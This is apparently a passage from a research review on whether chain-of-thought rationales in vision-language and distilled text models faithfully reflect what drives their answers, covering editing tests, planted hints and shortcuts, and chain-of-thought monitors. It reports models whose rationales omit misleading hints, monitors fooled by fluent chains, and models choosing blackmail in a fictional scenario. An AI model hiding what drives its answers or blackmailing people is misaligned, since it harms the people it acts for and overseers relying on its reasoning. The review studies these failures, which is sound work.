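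$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\,b_t = s_t\,].$$

For example, if a model commits to an answer at step 2 of 10 but writes it only at step 10, the two disagree at steps 2 to 9, and the score is 20%.

| Size | Qwen2.5 | Distilled version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 72.4% | 71.9% | −0.5 |
| 14 billion | 50.1% | 55.7% | +5.6 |
| 32 billion | 66.3% | 55.7% | −10.6 |

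Distillation had no consistent effect. The large drop at 32 billion parameters comes mostly from one benchmark and shrinks to 1.2 points without it. At 7 billion, the size closest to a small VLM, almost nothing changed.

Across the study's nine models, 58.0% of the mismatches were steps where the internal probability barely changed while the model kept writing. Much of this text seems to have been unnecessary. Cutting the chain at such a step left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step, and replacing the text at these steps with text from elsewhere made almost no difference.

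The alignment score tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own, so a post-hoc rationale can get a perfect score. Suppose a model settles on a wrong answer immediately and then writes ten steps to support it. The correct answer never becomes probable and never appears in the text, so the two count as perfectly aligned. Li and colleagues analyse right and wrong answers separately to limit such problems, but their averages are best read as a measure of timing on questions the model can solve.

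These results are compatible with the 65% figure. A distilled model could change its answer after the second sentence of its chain and then write eight more sentences that don't affect the answer. It would count as relying on its chain in the first study but score badly for timing in the second. Distilled text models probably use part of what they write, but a reader can't tell which part from the text.

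### Early commitment in vision-language models

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to 18 VLMs with 2 to 38 billion parameters, including twelve small ones with 8 billion or fewer. The models are general-purpose, either instruction-tuned or reasoning-trained, rather than students distilled for a classification task. The questions were mathematics and physics problems with diagrams, and illustrated school science questions.

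The models often favoured their final answer before writing anything or within the first few steps. When that answer was wrong, later steps tended to strengthen it. On MathVerse, the mathematics benchmark, truncating the chain made little difference to instruction-tuned models, while reasoning-trained models became steadily more accurate the more of the chain they were given. On the science questions, most models were accurate with very little of the chain and stayed accurate when given more. Recognising a melanoma or a porous weld is probably more like answering the science questions than solving a geometry problem. Work on rationale-enhanced decoding, a method for making VLMs use their rationales, likewise found that VLMs often ignore them.

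The researchers measured whether reasoning corrects mistakes by computing a net gain, which is the share of wrong first answers that reasoning fixes minus the share of right first answers that it overturns. If a model starts with 40 wrong answers and 60 right ones, then fixes 10 and overturns 6, its net gain is 10/40 − 6/60 = 0.15. Reasoning-trained models had larger gains than instruction-tuned ones. But the Qwen3-VL reasoning models gained most when the prompt described the problem fully in words, and gained less as more of the information moved into the image. Reasoning in text seems to have helped these models most with information that was already text.

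A second experiment tested whether a reader could tell from the chain what had led to the answer. The researchers chose problems stated entirely in the image and added a misleading hint to the prompt, for instance that a professor had indicated option B. The hint was the only relevant text, so any answer that followed it relied on the text rather than the image. All four models in this experiment, two instruction-tuned and two reasoning-trained, sometimes followed these hints.

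Another VLM then read each chain as a monitor. In one version, the monitor was told there might be a hint and judged whether it had influenced the reasoning. In the other, it judged only whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image. Reasoning-trained models mentioned the hint more often, so the informed monitor did fairly well with them. The uninformed monitor did poorly with them because their long, fluent chains made the hinted answer seem to come from a careful reading of the diagram. It did better with instruction-tuned models because their shorter chains contradicted the image in ways it could detect. A stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, scored about the same in a partial check.

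Like the uninformed monitor, a dermatologist reading the skin student model's rationales hasn't been told to look out for rulers.

### Editing the words or the picture

Some VLMs can zoom in on part of an image while they reason, which adds a cropped picture to the chain. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) edited the words and the crops separately in two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which learned to zoom through reinforcement learning. In one condition, GPT-4o inserted mistakes into the written steps. In the other, the researchers replaced each crop with a different region of the same image. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, on V\* Bench, which asks about small objects in large photographs, and on HR-Bench 4K, which uses very high-resolution images.

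| Model | Benchmark | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V\* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V\* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |

Wrong crops caused no statistically significant changes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence and rely on the text. They blame the training reward, which encouraged the models to zoom in whether or not they zoomed in on the right thing.

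That conclusion is too strong for this experiment alone, because the researchers kept the text fixed when they swapped the crops. Suppose a model zooms in on a mug, writes that the mug is blue, and answers "blue". Replacing the crop with a patch of wall leaves the sentence in place, so the model can still take the answer from it. The crop may have been essential for writing that sentence, but the swap tests only whether it has any further influence after the text is written. The full image also remains available, so the model could get the color from there.

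Their other checks support the suspicion. GPT-4o judged the crops relevant to the model's answer in only 50.0% of DeepEyes's cases on V\* Bench and 26.2% of Pixel-Reasoner's. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding tight crops that were enough to answer the question. The crops gained some influence in this model, but wrong crops still lowered accuracy on V\* Bench by only 3.66 points, compared with 17.80 for mistakes in the text.

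### Changing one clinical detail

Most of these tests count any change of answer, or any loss of accuracy, as a sign that the rationale matters. A stricter test would check whether the answer changes to the one the edited text supports. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test for medical VLMs, called CoT-Mediate, and applies it to LLaVA-Med (7 billion parameters) and MedGemma (4 billion). Both models are small, but neither was distilled from a teacher's rationales for this task. The questions come from VQA-RAD, a set of clinicians' questions about X-rays and other scans, and the main results cover those with a fixed choice of answers, nearly all yes/no.

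The test starts from the model's own rationale and answer. GPT-4o-mini changes exactly one clinical detail in the rationale, such as the side of the body, the size of a lesion or whether a finding is present. It also gives the implied answer, which is the answer someone would reach from the edited text alone. For example, if the model wrote that the heart appears enlarged and answered "yes" to a question about enlargement, the edited version might describe a heart of normal size, which implies "no". The model being tested then receives the edited text with the image and answers the question again.

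An edit is informative only if it implies a different answer from the one the model gives with its original rationale. Let $b_i$ be that baseline answer for item $i$, $a_i^{\text{impl}}$ the implied answer, and $a_i$ the model's answer after the edit. The eligible items are

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\, i : a_i^{\text{impl}} \neq b_i \,\},$$

and the Mediation Faithfulness Score is the share of them on which the model gives the implied answer:

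$$\text{MFS} = \frac{\big|\{\, i \in \mathcal{E} : a_i = a_i^{\text{impl}} \,\}\big|}{|\mathcal{E}|}.$$

In an invented set of 100 yes/no questions, the edit leaves the expected answer unchanged on 20. For instance, it might change a large pleural effusion to a small one when the question asks whether there is any effusion. The score excludes these 20 because a model that uses its rationale and one that ignores it would give the same answer. Of the other 80, the model switches to the implied answer on 48 and keeps its baseline answer on 32. Its score is 48/80, or 60%, and the remaining 40% are "decoupled". Dividing by all 100 would give 48% and understate how often the model followed the text.

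On a yes/no question, the implied answer is the other answer, so a model that guessed at random would score about 50%. A control rules out random guessing, because when GPT-4o-mini reworded the rationales without changing any clinical fact, the models changed their answers on only 0.5% to 3.3% of items, depending on the model and set-up.

Bhowal and colleagues presented each edited rationale in the prompt as outside evidence. They also tested each one by placing it where the model's own reasoning would go, so that the model only had to continue with an answer.

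| Model | Score with the edit as outside evidence | Score with the edit as the model's own text | Gap on items eligible both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% of 463 items | 73.5% of 479 items | 39.8 points, 460 items |
| MedGemma | 55.9% of 388 items | 61.6% of 406 items | 4.9 points, 364 items |

The gaps differ slightly from a simple subtraction of the scores because each delivery method has its own baseline answers and therefore its own eligible items.

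### Why the delivery method changes the verdict

LLaVA-Med mostly ignores its reasoning by the measure in the first column, but mostly follows it by the measure in the second. The model can treat a passage labelled as evidence as a claim to compare with the image. When the passage takes the place of the model's own reasoning, the model has to continue it, and language models learn to complete text consistently. A rationale-first student should be especially likely to give an answer that fits the rationale, since the two always agreed in its training data.

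LLaVA-Med followed the edited passage least often when the prompt described it as the model's own. It adopted the implied answer on 16.0% of items when the passage was labeled its "own earlier finding", about 24% when it was labeled a senior radiologist's or a medical student's note, and 34.3% when it was labeled "Evidence". MedGemma responded similarly to all four labels, though it followed the medical student slightly less often than the radiologist.

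The two set-ups differ in their instructions as well as in position. The evidence prompt asked for one word and, in the main condition, told the model to base its answer only on the evidence. The own-text version kept the original prompt, which asked the model to reason from the image. Removing the evidence-only instruction hardly affected LLaVA-Med, but it lowered MedGemma's score from 55.9% to 46.9%. Without that instruction, MedGemma would therefore also have shown a wider gap between the two methods. The format may matter too, because the test put LLaVA-Med's original reasoning inside tags that the researchers had requested but the model had not used.

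Bhowal and colleagues regard the own-text version as the stronger test and the evidence score as a lower bound on mediation. The own-text version is closer to how a rationale-first student works, but it can overstate mediation. It forces the model to continue from a statement that contradicts the image, and the model's own rationales may rarely do that.

The image still has some influence. When the researchers replaced it with a plain grey picture in the evidence set-up, MedGemma changed its answer on 68.3% of items, up from 55.9% with the real image. So on some items, the real image had kept the model from changing its answer to match the edited text. The same replacement raised LLaVA-Med's rate only from 36.3% to 38.7%.

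A larger problem is that many of the edits nearly rewrite the answer. LLaVA-Med's rationales average fewer than 11 words, and one reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence just restates the answer. In the own-text set-up, 285 of LLaVA-Med's 479 eligible items have edits that change whether a finding is present, and the model followed 86.0% of these edits. MedGemma followed 74.3% of its 171. Without these edits, the published counts give scores of about 55% for LLaVA-Med and 52% for MedGemma. Both models still use the text often, but much of the headline figure may come from copying a conclusion.

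Other details had less influence on the answer. When the edit swapped left and right, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer on 17.2% of 29 items and MedGemma on 47.4% of 38. The samples are small, and GPT-4o-mini may have misjudged some of the implied answers, which no clinician checked. Still, a radiologist has less reason to think that the answer depended on "left lung" in a rationale than on "mass present".

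### When an edit gives the wrong impression

Every edit adds text the model did not write, and the model's answer may be affected by how unusual that text is as well as by its content. The model may also detect and reverse the edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine text-only reasoning models, including models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took problems that every model had solved, inserted a wrong step, a false fact or random characters into the chain of thought, and let the model continue. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts, although early disruptions did more harm and small models recovered less often.

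An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake can mean that the model detected and corrected the mistake. Recovery often involved expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing preserved the content but removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy, so a changed result does not always mean that the content mattered. CoT-Mediate avoids the repair problem by requiring an immediate answer, but this also prevents the model from flagging errors in the rationale.

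Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tried to make edits more natural. They gave text-only reasoning models a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone, and inserted sentences into their reasoning to discourage it. Sentences the researchers wrote or took from other chains had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. They then had each model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail, so handwritten edits can evidently make a rationale look less influential than it is.

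For the skin student, this would mean sampling many rationales for one photograph and comparing the answers that follow "the border is smooth" with those that follow "the border is irregular". If the student never generates "the border is smooth" for this photograph, the method fails and only an artificial edit is possible.

### Following a rationale that hides the cause

Even a perfect editing test would measure mediation, which some authors treat as faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of the filler test that replaces the whole rationale with three dots and classes the rationale as faithful if the answer changes. It applies this test to rationales that had failed a different test because they did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. The two tests can therefore classify the same rationale differently. Under the definition used here,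 such a rationale is unfaithful because it leaves out the hint that decided the answer.

Macar and colleagues show how both can happen at once. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 student multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong option. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first few sentences of that chain, and let it finish 100 times. The model chose the hinted answer more often when they included more of the chain. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence.

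With the hint removed, it could affect the answer only through the sentences it had already shaped. It had affected which facts the model recalled and how often the model stopped to reconsider; the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the hint was present. An editing test on these chains would correctly find that the answer followed the text, but someone reading them would still not learn about the professor's hint.

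The same researchers found a similar pattern without planting a hint. They had Qwen3-8B, another text-only model, decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a particular gender and ethnicity. Certain justifications, such as calling the applicant overqualified, pushed the decision strongly towards "no". The name affected which justifications the model wrote, but they did not reveal the name's part in the decision.

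A researcher could run the transplant experiment on the skin student by taking the rationale it generates for a lesion beside a ruler, painting the ruler out of the photograph, and asking for a label with the old rationale in place. If the student still outputs "melanoma" with the old rationale, but outputs "harmless" when it generates a new one, then the ruler influenced the label through the rationale's sentence about the border.

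## Adding cues and finding shortcuts: does the rationale mention what moved the answer

Pairing an old rationale with an edited photograph would show how the ruler affects the label, but not whether a reader would learn about the ruler from the rationale. To test that, a researcher adds a cue that pushes the model toward a particular answer, keeps the cases where the answer shifts toward it, and checks whether the rationale mentions the cue.

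Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design with text-only models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In some prompts, the correct answer in every worked example was the first option, and in others the user tentatively suggested an answer. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the cues.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied a typical recent version to 12 text-only reasoning models. Each model answered a question without a hint, then again with a hint that endorsed a wrong answer. The hint counted as influential if the model switched to the endorsed answer. The score is

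$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose rationale acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

The test counts only answers that the hint influenced, because a rationale can be faithful without mentioning a hint that made no difference. Unlike the editing tests, this method leaves the model's own text unchanged, and the researcher knows in advance one thing the answer depended on.

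### The accuracy gap

A model that already favours the right answer will not change it when a cue endorses the same answer, so counting switches can miss part of a cue's influence. Balasubramanian and colleagues instead compare two versions of each question. In the set $D^+$ the cue favours the correct answer, and in $D^-$ it favours a wrong one. The accuracy gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}(D^+) - \text{accuracy}(D^-).$$

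Suppose a researcher edits photographs of 100 lesions. In $D^+$ there is a ruler beside every melanoma and no ruler beside any harmless mole, and in $D^-$ it is the other way round. The skin student gives these invented results:

| Result for the pair | Lesions |
|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 58 |
| Right only when the ruler helps | 32 |
| Right only when the ruler misleads | 2 |
| Wrong in both versions | 8 |

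Accuracy is 58 + 32 = 90% on $D^+$ and 58 + 2 = 60% on $D^-$, so the gap is 30 points. To check whether a gap is due to chance, Balasubramanian and colleagues use McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two results differ. Here $\chi^2 = (32-2)^2/(32+2) \approx 26.5$, far above the 3.84 needed for a p-value below 0.05.

They then use GPT-4.1 to sort the rationales from pairs like the 32 in the second row, where the cue changed a right answer to a wrong one. It sorts them by whether they credit the cue with influencing the answer, mention the cue but dismiss it, or never mention it. Only the first group counts as "articulating" the cue, so articulation is stricter than acknowledgment. The 32 pairs have 64 rationales, and if 8 credit the ruler, the articulation rate is 12.5%.

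### Text cues and image cues

Balasubramanian and colleagues used 100 questions from CV-Bench, a vision benchmark. Each question asks which of two objects, marked with a red and a blue box, is closer to the camera. They chose this task because it is hard for VLMs and depends on looking at the picture. They gave each text cue a rough counterpart in the image:

| Cue in the text | Cue in the image |
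|---|---|
| A sentence suggesting an answer | A suggested answer written on the picture |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the two options | Which object is on the left |

The twelve models fell into three classes. Six were instruction-tuned models with 3 to 78 billion parameters. Two, LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1, were classified as reasoning models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The other four, QVQ-72B, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

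The first two classes had articulation rates of effectively zero, however large the accuracy gap. The models trained by reinforcement learning had smaller gaps and much higher articulation rates. Even these models credited image cues less often than text cues, and they almost never credited the thickness of a box or the left-right position of the objects. They credited a cue more often when it conflicted with the correct answer.

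Some models' rationales didn't mention the cue but revealed its influence by contradicting the final answer. In one example, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest treating such reversals as a warning sign, but reversals were less common with image cues, whose influence readers have the fewest other ways to detect.

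LLaVA-CoT is the relevant model for distillation because it learned from GPT-4o's four-stage answers, though at 11 billion parameters it is slightly too large to count as small here. It is less clear how VLM-R1 was trained. Its developers call it "R1-style", after DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. If VLM-R1 learned the same way, LLaVA-CoT is the only model in the supervised class, and the models whose rationales don't mention the cue include one trained by reinforcement learning.

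The models compared also differ in more than training method. None of the four models in the reinforcement-learning class is known to be small, and three are closed commercial systems. Size alone can't explain why their rationales mention the cues more often, though, because instruction-tuned models with 72 and 78 billion parameters mentioned them as rarely as the small ones did.

Models trained by supervised imitation can also acknowledge the cues that influence their answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on text-only models, including two students of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The reasoning models, including these students, acknowledged marked answers and cultural hints more often than ordinary models did, but rarely acknowledged a cue based on the order of the options. Since the DeepSeek-R1 students also learned by imitating text, the content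 of the teacher's text may matter more than the use of imitation.

### Birds, backgrounds and blond hair

In the skin example, the student learned the ruler shortcut from its training data, whereas the cues above are added to a test question. Balasubramanian and colleagues studied shortcuts more like the ruler, using two image classification tasks that contain them naturally.

In the Waterbirds task, the model classifies a bird as a water bird or a land bird, and some pictures show a water bird against land or a land bird against water. In the other task, the model decides whether a person in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has blond hair. Blond hair is more common among the women in the collection, so a model that relies on gender tends to get blond women right and blond men wrong. The table gives percentages for six of the twelve models.

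| Model | Waterbirds accuracy, background helps / misleads | Rationales crediting background | CelebA accuracy, gender helps / misleads | Rationales crediting gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93 / 34 | 67 | 91 / 88 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96 / 64 | 76 | 91 / 88 | 0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 72 / 54 | 81 | 91 / 89 | 0 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95 / 36 | 94 | 94 / 87 | 0 |
| VLM-R1 | 93 / 29 | 83 | 85 / 89 | 0 |
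| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 / 90 | 70 | 92 / 87 | 0 |

LLaVA-CoT's rationales attributed the answer to the background 94% of the time, the highest rate of the twelve models, although they did not mention the cues in the depth questions. For CelebA, eleven models' rationales never attributed the answer to gender and QVQ's did so 1% of the time, even though many rationales mentioned the person's gender.

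Part of this contrast arises because gender hardly affected some of the answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell 32 points when the background was misleading, but only 3 when gender was. VLM-R1's accuracy rose slightly when gender was misleading. A rationale that omits gender may be faithful if gender didn't affect the answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro allows a fairer comparison because its gaps were similar, at 7 points for background and 5 for gender. Its explanations cited the background 70% of the time but never cited gender, so the model does seem more likely to cite some cues than others.

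The high rates for Waterbirds are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look. The photographs don't come in matched pairs, so the test can't identify which answers the background changed. A model could also write "the bird is standing in water" because descriptions of water birds usually include that sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the background in most of its rationales even though misleading backgrounds reduced its accuracy only slightly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy fell by 59 points, yet it cited the background slightly less often than Gemini did.

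### Reasons that sound reasonable

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a model's rationale mentions a cue when the cue sounds like a reasonable basis for an answer. A bird's surroundings are a sensible clue to its species, and a hint in the question is at least some evidence. The thickness of a box or a person's gender is a poor reason, so the rationale omits it. They offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that they have no theory to explain the difference.

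Young's results complicate the hypothesis that models are more likely to mention reasonable cues. The models acknowledged a hint taken from unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4% of influenced cases, compared with 53.9% for a Stanford professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that they had chosen the same answer before. Yet citing a professor is surely more respectable than citing a stolen answer key. The hypothesis could still hold if "reasonable" means informative rather than respectable, because a stolen key is excellent evidence of the right answer. Young also told the models to use the stolen information, which makes it easier to mention.

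The ranking also depends on how the rationales are judged. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young's other method first searched for keywords and sent only the remaining cases to three other models. It put the professor hint at 97.3%, higher than any other type, apparently because many rationales mentioned the professor without crediting the professor's opinion. Across all hints, the two methods gave acknowledgment rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, so these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how the rationales were judged.

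Imitation is another reason to expect that a distilled student won't mention a shortcut, although this is an inference that no experiment has confirmed. A student that perfectly imitates an answer-conditioned teacher writes only justifications that the teacher would write for some label. If none of those mentions the ruler, the student won't either, however much the ruler affects its label. With Waterbirds, the same argument predicts that the student will often mention the water, because the teacher would.

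Students pick up their teachers' habits of explanation. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that text-only students whose teacher had seen the answers tended to state an answer early in their own reasoning, even on new mathematics problems with no answer supplied. They did this more often than students whose teacher had not seen the answers, and the gap was still 9.4 points on the 387 problems that all the models in the comparison solved. A teacher's habit of leaving certain causes out of its explanations could transfer in the same way.

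The problem may be worse if a developer can copy only the teacher's final answers. Using a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A student trained on the final answers of such a model would learn from explanations that leave out the acknowledgment.

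### More acknowledgment and more errors

*Beyond What They Say* tested whether a model that mentions a misleading cue is also better at resisting it. It used four general-purpose VLMs of 4 to 9 billion parameters, none of them distilled for the task. In one task, the models had to name the colour of a polygon, and another task used COCO photographs with recoloured objects. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it had answered correctly without a cue.

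Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 50 polygon questions with marks added to each picture that endorsed a wrong answer, and again with an added sentence endorsing the same answer. Choosing that answer counts as a "targeted error", which is "silent" if the rationale mentions neither cue. The model made 44 targeted errors with the marks alone, 40 of them silent, and 49 with both cues, 6 of them silent.

The model had become more open and more wrong at once. In numbers,

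$$\text{silent error rate} = \text{targeted error rate} \times (1 - \text{share of those errors that mention a cue}).$$

With the marks alone, the product is $0.88 \times (1 - 4/44) = 0.80$, and with both cues it is $0.98 \times (1 - 43/49) = 0.12$. The second factor fell so much that the product dropped even though the first factor rose.

Most of the increase in cue mentions came from mentions of the sentence. Of the 49 rationales given with the targeted errors, 35 mentioned only the sentence, 3 only the marks, 5 both and 6 neither. An auditor who counted a mention of either cue would report 88%, but only 16% of the rationales mentioned the marks on the picture.

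| Task | Model | Questions | Targeted errors, marks → both cues | Silent errors, marks → both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Polygons | Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| Polygons | InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons | Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| COCO photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| COCO photographs | Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
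| COCO photographs | InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| COCO photographs | Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

Silent errors rose in all four models on the photographs, which are closer to real classification, so the large fall in silence is not a general rule. It does show that a model can be open about a cue without resisting it, and a factory inspector needs both openness and resistance. The second cue also influenced the models more strongly and was easier to put into words, so the comparison can't show that mentioning a cue makes a model more likely to follow it.

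Asking the model to disclose cues did not reliably help either. An instruction to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent errors on 40 polygon questions from 6 to none, but the model still made 39 targeted errors. On 65 photographs, the same instruction raised the targeted error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%.

Researchers have also begun to run perturbation tests on medical images, as in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models Using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll et al., 2025). These tests are more useful to a clinic than tests on coloured polygons, provided they include the shortcuts found in the clinic's own photographs.

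### Whether silence means unfaithfulness

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to judging faithfulness by whether a rationale mentions an added hint. A model's computation spreads over many parts of the network, and a few sentences have to leave most of it out, so a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The paper describes the hint test as measuring "verbalized sensitivity to a known intervention", which is useful to know but narrower than faithfulness.

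Its experiments used text-only questions and mainly three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the influenced rationales were unfaithful. The researchers then sampled up to 128 rationales for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ would mention the hint. If $n$ samples follow the hint and $c$ of those mention it, the formula is

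$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If 4 of 20 such samples mention the hint, the chance of at least one mention is 20% with one attempt and about 62% with four. Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts when the hint was a professor's opinion. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, and that more attempts can fill in what is missing.

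That inference is shaky because any fixed chance of mentioning the hint will produce a rising curve. If a model mentioned it in 13% of its rationales at random, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 89\%$. A doctor, who reads only one rationale, would still have just a 13% chance of seeing the mention. The researchers reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every hint, but the curves stayed almost flat when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked by black squares. Flat curves only show that the small models almost never mentioned those hints, which the paper's own reasoning treats as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness. A ruler in a photograph is probably more like the black squares than like a hint attributed to a professor.

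The paper's other main argument uses causal mediation, which separates the two paths from input to answer. Let $p_h(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given input $x$ and rationale $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the input with the hint and the rationale the model writes for it. The direct effect changes only the input, and the indirect effect changes only the rationale:

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)].$$

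Suppose the skin student gives melanoma a probability of 0.30 for a photograph without a ruler. If we add the ruler but keep the original rationale, the probability rises to 0.45, a direct effect of 0.15. If we instead use the photograph without the ruler and the rationale written when the ruler was present, the probability is 0.70, an indirect effect of 0.40. In the three small models, the professor hint had a clear indirect effect on every set of questions, even though the rationales did not mention it. The metadata hint affected answers mostly directly, while the black squares affected them mostly through the rationale.

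These results show that a silent rationale need not be post-hoc. Whether it is also faithful depends partly on the definition. Many silent rationales are faithful if the stated reasons only need to have played some part in the answer. Under the stricter definition used here, silent rationales are unfaithful, though perhaps only in part.

Balasubramanian and colleagues defend cue tests on practical grounds. Methods that check for consistency across related questions assume a model's beliefs are consistent, and methods that score the importance of each input word may themselves be unfaithful. Checking for a known cue assumes less, but it depends on a good judge. The judge in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* agreed with human annotations 80% of the time overall, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated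 two of their other tests on rationales that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Adding a cue at test time is a poor substitute for studying a shortcut the model could have learned in training, such as a ruler that appears in the training photographs. A more direct experiment would be to plant a shortcut in a student's training images, have a teacher write ordinary rationales, and check whether the trained student mentions the shortcut. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that they did not do controlled training of this kind, and no published study appears to have done it with a distilled VLM.

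The closest experiment used text. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, built training sets of 1,000 examples in which an irrelevant feature matched the label perfectly. In one set, every offensive post was long and every harmless post was short. They fine-tuned models either on labels alone or on human explanations followed by labels, then tested them on data without the pattern. They measured reliance on the feature by its correlation with the model's predictions, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match.

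| Model | Correlation, labels only | Correlation, with explanations | Accuracy gain from explanations, cue planted | Accuracy loss from explanations, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci, 175 billion parameters | 0.384 | 0.167 | 6.9 points | 1.8 points |
| GPT-3 Ada, 2.7 billion | 0.728 | 0.606 | 1.8 points | 13.2 points |

This is partly encouraging for distillation, because training on explanations made models rely less on the shortcut even though no explanation warned against it. Explanations that GPT-3 wrote after seeing the correct labels also helped, raising accuracy by 8.3 and 10.1 points on the two datasets tested. But the model closest in size to a small VLM improved least and still relied heavily on the planted feature.

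In their main experiments, Ludan and colleagues do not test whether the explanations mentioned the feature, and they don't claim that the human explanations make the model's behaviour faithfully interpretable. One of their results suggests that the explanations might not mention it. When post length was the shortcut for offensiveness, training Davinci on explanations lowered the correlation only from 0.770 to 0.670, and accuracy was 53.4%, barely better than guessing. The human explanations discuss what a post implies about women or other groups. A model trained on them would presumably give similar reasons while its label mostly followed the length of the post.

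*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tested another planted shortcut on COCONUT, a method in which a text model reasons in hidden numerical states instead of words. The study rearranged a multiple-choice training set so that C was correct 75% of the time. After training, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original set. This bias resembles the preference for certain letters in the PMC-VQA benchmark, which a written rationale about lesions would reveal no better than a hidden state would.

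A model trained with reinforcement learning may reason less when it finds a shortcut. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained a text model on questions about what characters in a story believe, using a dataset with exploitable patterns. A judging model's score for logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10, while its score for "faithfulness" rose from 3.2 to 9.8. The second score rewarded the absence of invented facts, and a model that hardly reasons has few chances to invent any. A student trained by imitation is unlikely to reveal a shortcut by reasoning less, because its training rewards a full paragraph in the teacher's style.

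Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied when imitation teaches a model to use its written steps. They trained tiny models from scratch on sums with one intermediate step, and corrupted that step in some of the training examples. When few steps were corrupted, the models took their answers from the written step. When the share of corrupted steps passed a threshold, they learned to compute the answer directly from the question and ignore the step. In one setting with 10% of the steps corrupted, a model first learned to use the step, then learned to skip it later in training. They also tested a shortcut, but their text and their definition of the measure support opposite interpretations of the result.

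Answer-conditioned rationales resemble the clean case, so student models trained on them may also tend to follow the rationales they write. This is only a guess, because arithmetic problems differ from questions about photographs in many ways.

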